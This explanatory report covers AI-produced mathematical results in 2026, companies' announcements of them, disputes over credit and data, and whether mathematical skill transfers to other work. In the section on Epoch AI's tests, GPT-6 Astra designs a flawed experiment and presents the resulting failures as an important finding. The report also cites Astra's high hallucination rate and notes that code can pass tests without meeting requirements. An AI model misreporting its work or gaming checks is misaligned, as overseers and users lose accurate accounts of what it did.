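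It is harder to say how much the people at OpenAI contributed. The company says its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after hearing from experts, passed drafts back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admits that the process was "not as clean as we would like". It later added example prompts that "aim to simulate" these interactions, but these don't show what its staff actually typed. Telling a model which strategy to retry could easily count as contributing a mathematical idea, so some of the five proofs may have broken the organisers' rules even if they are correct.

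Google DeepMind handled this better with its system Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene while the system worked. They published the raw prompts and outputs, and emailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. Aletheia answered six questions and offered no solution to the other four, whereas OpenAI submitted an attempt at every question. Most of the experts Google consulted judged all six answers correct, though only five of seven did on question 8. Google still used human judgement to choose the better of two versions of the system for each question, and some of the experts had ties to the company.

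If both companies were right about their own results, their systems together solved eight of the ten questions, all except the first and third. The organisers had managed only two with public models.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the one independent attempt to grade the February answers. In *RMA*, they asked at least three mathematicians to judge each proof without knowing which system had written it, and counted a proof as correct only if all of them agreed that it was. Aletheia got five correct and one disputed, which closely matches Google's own account. A submission they label "GPT-5.2R", apparently OpenAI's, got three correct, four disputed and three wrong. If it is OpenAI's, at least two of the five proofs that the company still defended failed to convince every expert. Zhao and colleagues were also testing their own rival system, which did best with eight correct, so they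 too had an interest in the outcome.

The organisers closed most of these gaps in the second round, in June 2026. They ran every system themselves, accepted only publicly available models, and had 30 specialists referee the anonymous answers (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). OpenAI and three academic teams took part. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten new questions, and one proof used a new approach that impressed the referees. But the referees also found that the systems often treated routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Several answers to one question copied phrases from the questioner's earlier paper, sometimes line by line, without citing it.

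Zhao and colleagues give ChatGPT 5.5 Pro three passes out of ten on these questions. This score is not directly comparable with the five that OpenAI claimed in February, because the questions were different and the company had used an unreleased model with human help. The stricter rules let readers know what the three passes measure.

First Proof is also less financially independent than it was at first. By June it had received unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic and was expecting money from Google's charitable arm. Unlike Epoch AI in 2024, the organisers disclosed this alongside the results, and they barred the mathematicians who contributed questions from paid work for AI companies until the end of September.

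### The four cases side by side

The table covers only announcements that people disputed, so it can't show how often companies overstate their results. People rarely check accurate, uncontroversial announcements this closely. All four announcements also come from OpenAI, so they can't be used to rank OpenAI against companies whose claims have had less scrutiny.

| Announcement | What OpenAI claimed | What checking found | Time to correction | Kind of overstatement |
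|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | About 25% of problems solved | Around 10% for the released model | 17 weeks | Arguably generality |
| Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 35 of 42 points, gold-medal level | No serious errors known; Google DeepMind's official score was the same | No correction needed | None clear |
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Ten unsolved problems solved | All ten solutions were already in the literature | A few days | Novelty |
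| First Proof, February 2026 | Six of ten proofs probably correct | OpenAI withdrew one; experts may dispute others | Six days | Correctness, slightly; human help unclear |

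## Open problems solved by AI in 2026 and how companies announced them

Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled four famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. An Anthropic employee working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic then published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. All four results are correct, so any fault in the companies' announcements must lie outside the mathematics.

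### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked for the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one centimetre apart among n points on a sheet of paper. A square grid with one-centimetre spacing gives nearly 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours and each pair uses two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a centimetre, points five steps apart along a row or column are one centimetre apart, and so are points that differ by three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid now has 12 partners, so the total is close to 6n. With larger grids and well-chosen spacings, the multiple of n keeps growing, but extremely slowly.

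Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. If u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, his conjecture was that

u(n) ≤ n^(1 + o(1))

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. In other words, for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, u(n) should be smaller than n to that power once n is large enough. The best upper limit anyone had proved, in 1984, was a constant times n^(4/3), so there was plenty of room for the conjecture to be wrong.

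OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. This contradicts the conjecture however small δ is. The result has no obvious practical use. If δ were 0.01, such an arrangement would be guaranteed ten pairs per point only once n reached 10^100. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as the first time a large language model had resolved a "somewhat famous problem."

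Nine mathematicians published a companion paper at the same time as the proof. Mathematicians normally spend months after an announcement checking an argument, simplifying it and tracing its sources, but here much of that work was ready on the first day. Because the nine had the proof, they could add the credit that the model had left out. Only OpenAI could have supplied the prompts and other details that Ochigame found missing.

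### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any external force. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather.

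The term (u · ∇)u lets a fluid concentrate its motion in a smaller and smaller region, as water speeds up towards a plughole. The viscosity term smooths the motion out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the concentrating effect can ever exceed the smoothing, making a flow that starts smooth reach unlimited speed in a finite time. They call this a singularity or "blow-up". Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

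The institute's official description allows four answers, labelled A to D. A and B state that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, while C and D state that a flow can break down if a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. The flow starts at rest and develops into a vortex that spirals inwards while growing longer and thinner. Its central region shrinks and speeds up, but the total energy stays finite. The large terms in the equations must cancel almost exactly to keep the required force smooth as the speed grows without bound.

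Many people think the problem asks whether a fluid can blow up on its own. OpenAI's proof doesn't answer that, because it uses an outside force. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that the official description has always permitted such a force, so the company did not switch to an easier question after failing at the real one. Plus Magazine reassured its readers that planes won't fall out of the sky, since the result doesn't affect the contexts in which people use the equations.

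### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI described its method in much more detail than it had in May. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the Millennium problems still open and a few other problems. They used many copies of the model, called agents, organised into groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave the variants that would prove smoothness and those that would disprove it to separate groups.

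The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up with no outside force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached the answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

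Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about ten, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). They also told reporters that the effort took at least 1,000 times as much computing as some earlier problems that had cost about $2,000, and Fortune (2026) used this to calculate a cost of about $2 million. Other reports put it at $22.5 million, based on what OpenAI charges for Astra. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated $15 million at Astra's public prices for the 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, that the agents wrote. About 130 billion of those tokens went on Navier–Stokes, which would make its share $6.5 million.

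These numbers give readers an idea of how much effort failed, which companies usually leave out. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one. It spent more than half of the tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. This is not a proper failure rate, because the researchers abandoned the other problems early, but it is far more informative than the "selection" of ten successes that the company published in August.

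OpenAI told reporters about its Navier-Stokes result on a press call before other people could read the proof. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) criticised the company for this on the same day. Within hours of the call, OpenAI released a 166-page proof and the Lean version, which anyone can check by computer without trusting the company, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

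The Navier–Stokes problem has been solved in the form the Clay institute posed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that the proof, if it survived further scrutiny, was the most important an AI model had yet found, by a significant margin. According to Popular AI, the institute still listed the problem as unsolved in mid-September. This is not evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers a prize.

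OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money. The Next Web found this suspicious and suggested that a company with an unambiguous solution would want it. But the computing probably cost more than $1 million, and by then OpenAI was in a bitter argument about who deserved the credit.

### The dispute over credit and user data

OpenAI started its effort because of a false rumour that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI then solved it within a week. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year on related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, and in September, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blow-up for three sets of fluid equations. The most important proof was for the Euler equations with a smooth external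 force.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted more time. Willison describes their papers as hastily published, and Buckmaster apologised for how badly they read, blaming outside pressure. Buckmaster gave most of the credit for the underlying programme to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing forced blow-ups without AI. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's paper also places its construction in a line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

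Buckmaster's most serious question was whether OpenAI had trained its new model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had been putting into Codex throughout their project. He told Fortune that he became alarmed because the model had used the same approach as theirs. He also said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. In a public post reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he questioned the sentence in OpenAI's account about having trained the model since 28 August. By that date, the drafts with the Euler breakthrough could already have been in Codex for nearly two weeks.

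OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It added that the two proofs differ significantly, and that even the Euler results are different theorems, since one involves an outside force and the other doesn't. The company also said that, although it considers this unlikely, it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

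Whether OpenAI could have trained on the pair's prompts depends partly on the kind of account they used. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers type in by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. Willison complains that AI companies never explain what using data "to improve model performance" involves. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on secure computers without live access to the web. Both statements are about the run, but Buckmaster was also asking about the training that came before it.

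The case against OpenAI is weak on the public evidence. Its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, presumably including the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so two teams could have reached a similar approach from the same published source. OpenAI also assigned every official variant of the problem, including the two that allow an outside force, so its agents didn't need a hint to try one. But outsiders can't rule out the suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists information that would help settle it: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs. OpenAI holds most of this information and has a stake in the outcome.

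The two sides also disagree about a private conversation on 6 September. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him twice that he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck denies ever trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the remark about careers, which he says he withdrew immediately. Sam Altman said everyone on OpenAI's side had acted with integrity. No independent party has examined either account.

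Another of Buckmaster's objections may matter more for judging the company's claims. Bubeck's first message described the proof as the work of a model "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. According to OpenAI's own post, people chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result was promising, moved thousands of agents, and arranged for groups to share their ideas. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed much to the mathematics.

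Both descriptions can be accurate if one person uses "input" to mean mathematical ideas and the other uses it to mean managing the search. The run might well count as autonomous under the rules of First Proof, which forbid human mathematical ideas. But a ministry that bought the same model would get very different results if its staff typed in the question and waited. The published account is much more useful than the phrase in Bubeck's message because it lets readers judge how much the people contributed.

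The rumour also helped, because researchers will spend far more on a problem if they believe somebody has just solved it. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents. The same thing could easily happen again in mathematics, which gives researchers a reason to keep quiet about unfinished work.

Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working on the Navier–Stokes problem and on 20 November announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. Few people noticed, because Alpöge had bigger news that day.

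### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 have no divisors except 1 and themselves. There are 25 of them below 100 and 78,498 below one million, and they become rarer as numbers grow. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and at one million its estimate is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of x.

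Bernhard Riemann found this by studying the zeta function. For large enough values of s it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians have a way of extending it to other complex numbers. Some of the points where it equals zero are easy to find. Each of the rest adds a kind of wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows faster the larger the "real part" of that point is. Riemann conjectured that all these points have a real part of exactly 1/2. A single one with a real part of 0.8 would eventually produce errors of around x^0.8, far above the square root.

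Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and announced it in a four-page note on his own website. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) contrasts the note with the wrong proofs that people post every year. Alpöge is a respected number theorist, and he released his proof as Lean code instead of a paper. The code is about 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in Lean by hand.

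Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported the first results from checking the proof within hours. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One independent program checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an Anthropic product. This would be a concern if the result depended on his work alone, but dozens of other people also compiled the code.

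On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and its library Mathlib jointly certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions:

1. The formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
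4. Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written by different people in different programming languages.

The first and third conditions guard against a valid proof of the wrong statement. Alpöge could not have made the problem easier by adjusting the definitions, because he had to prove a statement already in the library.

Few people can say why the proof works. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it grew past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) distinguish knowledge from understanding. On their view, certification gave mathematicians publicly stated grounds for accepting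 the theorem, but understanding it is a separate achievement.

Alpöge partly explained who contributed what. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first steered the search through an easier version of the problem, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The work was therefore a collaboration between a model and an expert, and Alpöge presented it as one. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his opening sentence, which says only that he believes he has found a proof "working with Claude".

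Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a smaller result on the same subject in a much more readable form. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. Anthropic released a paper, a Lean proof and a shorter note in which two of its mathematicians restated the argument for specialists. Two outside experts examined the paper at short notice. The company wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. The far more important result in November came with much less explanation, although Alpöge, not the company, published it.

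### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation maps it into itself. If a space has complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, with at least two, every linear transformation of it has an invariant line of this kind.

A Hilbert space is a space in which lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry, even when it has infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a linear transformation that can't stretch lengths by more than some fixed factor) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. The single point zero and the whole space don't count, since every operator maps them into themselves. The space must also be "separable", which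 excludes spaces too large for the problem to be interesting.

The answer is no. On 2 December Anthropic published an operator that has no such subspace. According to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), the paper is only five pages long. Anthropic released it with a Lean proof and credited both to an internal Claude model, which it has not released. The company said its researchers had read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

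*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes an independent check from four days later. The auditors rebuilt the proof from scratch, ran it through three separate checking programs, and found no missing steps or extra assumptions. They also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples decades ago in Banach spaces, a broader class in which lengths are defined but angles need not be, so a proof that used a Banach space that was not a Hilbert space would have been correct but not new. Reading the definitions therefore established both what the result was about and that it was new.

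This is the easiest of the four results for an outsider to assess. A specialist can read its five pages in an afternoon, and anyone who doubts the specialist can run the code.

### Complaints that survive a correct proof

The signatories' complaint about haste is now somewhat weaker. Mathematicians used to need months or years to check a major proof, but with the Lean code they established within about a day that the Riemann hypothesis was true. A simple enough result may not need Lean. In July Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when other polynomials can reverse a transformation given by polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude worked on it during the football World Cup final and that Alpöge then announced the result in a casual post on X. According to the article, several independent mathematicians have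 since verified the result, so the informal announcement misled nobody about the mathematics.

Haste caused other problems. Because of the race with OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge published papers they knew were hard to read. The Riemann proof appeared before anyone could explain it. OpenAI had to correct or withdraw some of its October results within days. Mathematicians can check code overnight, but they need months to understand an argument and judge how much it matters. A newspaper that reports a theorem's importance on the first day must therefore rely mostly on the company's description and a few quick reactions.

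When a company publishes a Lean proof, secrecy about its methods is no longer a good reason to doubt the theorem, but it can still hide the human help, the failures and the cost. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes account improved on its announcement in May, so Ochigame's criticism of the earlier result doesn't fully apply to the later one. But the logs that might settle the argument with Buckmaster remain private. OpenAI also chose how much detail to release, and it may choose differently when a result is less flattering.

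Mathematicians can also be vague about their use of AI. Hadari and Koberda write that in September one of them had to give a journal an opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. In a note at the end, the author disclosed having prepared the paper with the help of AI. That wording could describe a paper written entirely by a model, or one where the author had the main idea and checked every line. Universities would also benefit from clear disclosure rules.

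The complaint about attribution holds up best. Lean can't help with it, because it records which theorems a proof uses, not where the ideas came from. Alpöge and Claude may still have drawn on other people's work, even though the code for the Riemann proof depends directly only on Mathlib. Specialists found the uncredited sources of the unit distance result by reading the argument. This will be much harder for the Riemann proof, which has 17 million lines of code and no paper to guide them. Unpublished sources are even harder to trace, because readers can't recognise ideas that have never appeared in print.

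Officials might reasonably leave questions of credit to mathematicians, except when a company's tools handle other people's confidential work. A government laboratory that puts unpublished research into a commercial AI system needs to know whether the supplier may train on it. OpenAI's carefully worded admission in September is a good reason to settle this in the contract.

The companies were fairly restrained about what their results imply for other abilities. In August Anthropic presented its result only as an example of progress in mathematics. OpenAI was bolder and described its Navier–Stokes result as further evidence that "we are now in the next period of AI progress". As a claim about speed, this is hard to fault, since no AI had solved a Millennium problem before. But a customer might read it as a promise about the product, which the result would not support, because OpenAI had used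 an unreleased model, thousands of agents and millions of dollars to answer one question whose answer a computer could check.

Some of the boldest conclusions came from people with no commercial interest in the results. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote that people had long ago named this theorem as the canary in the coal mine for dangerous AI. He compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams, who quotes him, thinks he may be right but could also be completely wrong, because the skill needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over from abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming to practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

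## Whether success in mathematics shows general ability

The Leiden Declaration criticizes companies for treating mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning, a complaint Portegies repeated to Cursor. Williams's doubt about planning a wedding is similar. A ministry rarely needs to prove theorems, but it might buy a model because the model proved one. That could be a mistake even if the proof is correct.

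### Training on answers that a computer can check

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually improve it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions written by people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. This requires judging which attempts succeeded, and paying people to read millions of answers is slow and expensive.

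In mathematics a computer can do the marking. If the answer is a number, a program compares it with the known answer. If it is a formal proof, Lean checks it. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In the version given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), slightly simplified here, training adjusts the model to maximise

average of verify(y, y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

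Here y is the model's answer, y* is the correct one, and verify is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The KL term measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving, which discourages unnecessary changes.

For example, the model might try one problem eight times and get it right twice. Training then makes the reasoning in those two attempts more likely in future. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need many problems of the right difficulty. In mathematics, computers can generate them.

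Computers can also check some other kinds of work by running software against tests, looking up facts in a database or seeing who won a game. Some of these checks are easy to fool. For example, code can pass its tests without doing what the customer wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the opposite fault, a program that rejects a correct answer because its format was unexpected. Lean is much harder to fool, which adds to the appeal of mathematics.

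A company that wants to sell a general assistant hopes that skill at problems a program can check will carry over to work that no program can check, such as making sure a minister's briefing doesn't leave out the most important risk. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University explains the corporate interest in mathematics. He says people are recognising that "the key to general intelligence" is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

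### How OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence" and the most intelligent model in the world. The first score in the announcement is 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, alongside a reminder that the model had already helped solve long-standing mathematical problems. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said AGI had arrived. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, made a weaker claim and called the model the automated research intern he had wanted.

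OpenAI follows the FrontierMath score with results on abstract puzzles and computer security. It also reports separate tests of practical tasks, rather than arguing that the model must be good at office work because it is good at mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Because the company offers this other evidence for its general claim, the Declaration's complaint applies better to Brockman's remark and the opening lines, which are all that many people will have read, than to the whole announcement.

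The FrontierMath score is a limited measure even of mathematics. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), each answer must be one exact number, with about 20 digits or more. That makes lucky guesses practically impossible, but it excludes questions whose answer is a proof or an explanation. Astra's poor results on the open Erdős problems suggest that success on these exam questions doesn't carry over very far even to mathematical research.

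### Uneven ability within mathematics

Days after OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models were not yet better than people at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, they would be producing far more results, because they work so much faster than people. He didn't claim to know exactly which aspects they were better at, and he expected that his post would soon be interesting mainly as a record of what models could do in early August.

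One possible boundary is between proofs and counterexamples. Counterexamples made up most of the celebrated results by August. As The Next Web points out, a system looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until it finds one, which would suit models trained on problems where a computer can mark each guess. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes it very hard to maintain that models are good only at counterexamples. OpenAI's release of more than 350 findings in October also looks rather like the flood of results he hadn't seen, though many results of some kinds wouldn't show that models are good at all kinds.

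Gowers suggested that a better sign of broad mathematical ability would be models proving theorems by surprising methods that seem natural and beautiful in hindsight and are hard to find by accident. Nobody can yet say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets this standard, because nobody has explained how it works.

Working mathematicians also find models more useful for some parts of the job than for others. Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote in August that models helped him most by speeding up coding and literature searches, which had never taken much of his time. He thought some conversations with models had begun to improve his understanding of mathematics in 2026, but the effect was still small.

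### Experiments on transfer

The most direct way to test the companies' assumption is to train a model only on mathematics and see how its other abilities change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with correct answers as the reward, and another to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems.

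They then gave both copies four tests in each of three groups. The first group was mathematics. The second covered reasoning in science, programming, planning and medicine. The third covered language tasks that need less reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
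|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions lost more than half of its score on the other language tasks. Its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning stayed at about 70%. In programming, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, and imitation lowered it to 21.9%. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found the same general pattern. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other tasks.

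The two copies were four points apart in mathematics but 32 points apart on the other language tasks, so an official who knows only a model's mathematics score can't tell whether its other abilities improved.

The benefits of reinforcement learning are less certain than the damage from imitation. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. This gives great weight to tests on which the base model scored very low. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total gain for other reasoning. One conversation test likewise accounts for most of the gain on the language tasks. The model gained only 6.3, 0.8 and 5.0 percentage points on the other three language tests.

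A base model may also fail a test because it doesn't give answers in the form that the marking program expects. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model trained to find counterexamples improved on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The base model scored only 13% largely because it ignored the required answer format, so the last ten points are better evidence of transfer than the earlier gain. Even those points only show transfer from one kind of mathematics to another.

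Huan and colleagues think imitation does harm because it trains the model to write more like another model, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does. After reinforcement learning, the words whose use changed most were largely logical ones such as "but" and "so". The team's measurements of the model's internal activity support this explanation less well. On the other language tasks, reinforcement learning shifted that activity by 36.9 units and imitation by 38.2, a tiny difference compared with the gap in scores.

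So Portegies had some support for telling NRC that general reasoning improves with mathematics, at least for some training methods. But results from a model with 14 billion parameters can't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's skill at office work comes from training on mathematics, since companies also train their leading models on software and many other kinds of work. There is also less research on tasks without checkable answers, where governments most need it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) observes that studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly train and test models on tasks with checkable answers.

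### How closely benchmark scores rise together

If models that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at other things, a buyer can use a mathematics score to estimate a model's other abilities, whether or not mathematics caused them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives some idea of how reliable that estimate is. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering.

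Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI found that the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress, so a model that leads in mathematics is very unlikely to be years behind in programming.

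By Lee's figures, a ministry that chose the model with the best mathematics score would not have chosen the best one for programming. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern across most generations of Anthropic's models, although the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point in two recent ones. Small gaps deserve some caution because reported scores for the same model can differ. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, two points above Lee's figure.

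Scores in different subjects can rise together without ability in one producing ability in another. Pupils who are good at mathematics are often good at history too, but extra mathematics lessons won't teach them history. Companies that spend more on computing and data tend to improve their models at many things at once, which would also make scores rise together.

The index also compares models with one another, not with people, so a model could have equal scores in two subjects while being better than any human in the first and worse than a trainee in the second. Most benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to mark, so even a perfect correlation among them would be little evidence of how well models do work that is hard to mark.

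### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tried to measure that kind of work by giving models its employees' jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

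The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Astra had mastered graduate mathematics, which we probably wouldn't expect of a person who designed an experiment this badly.

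*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newer ones, which by then led the index. None met the standard for employees.

These results come from a handful of tasks at a single research organisation, judged against a high standard. Hong and colleagues also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. A reader who sees only the verdict could miss how much routine work models already do.

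Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found both progress and weaknesses in Astra. On simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Its analysis was better, but its presentation was worse. Its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, which means that when Astra didn't answer a question correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of saying that it didn't know.

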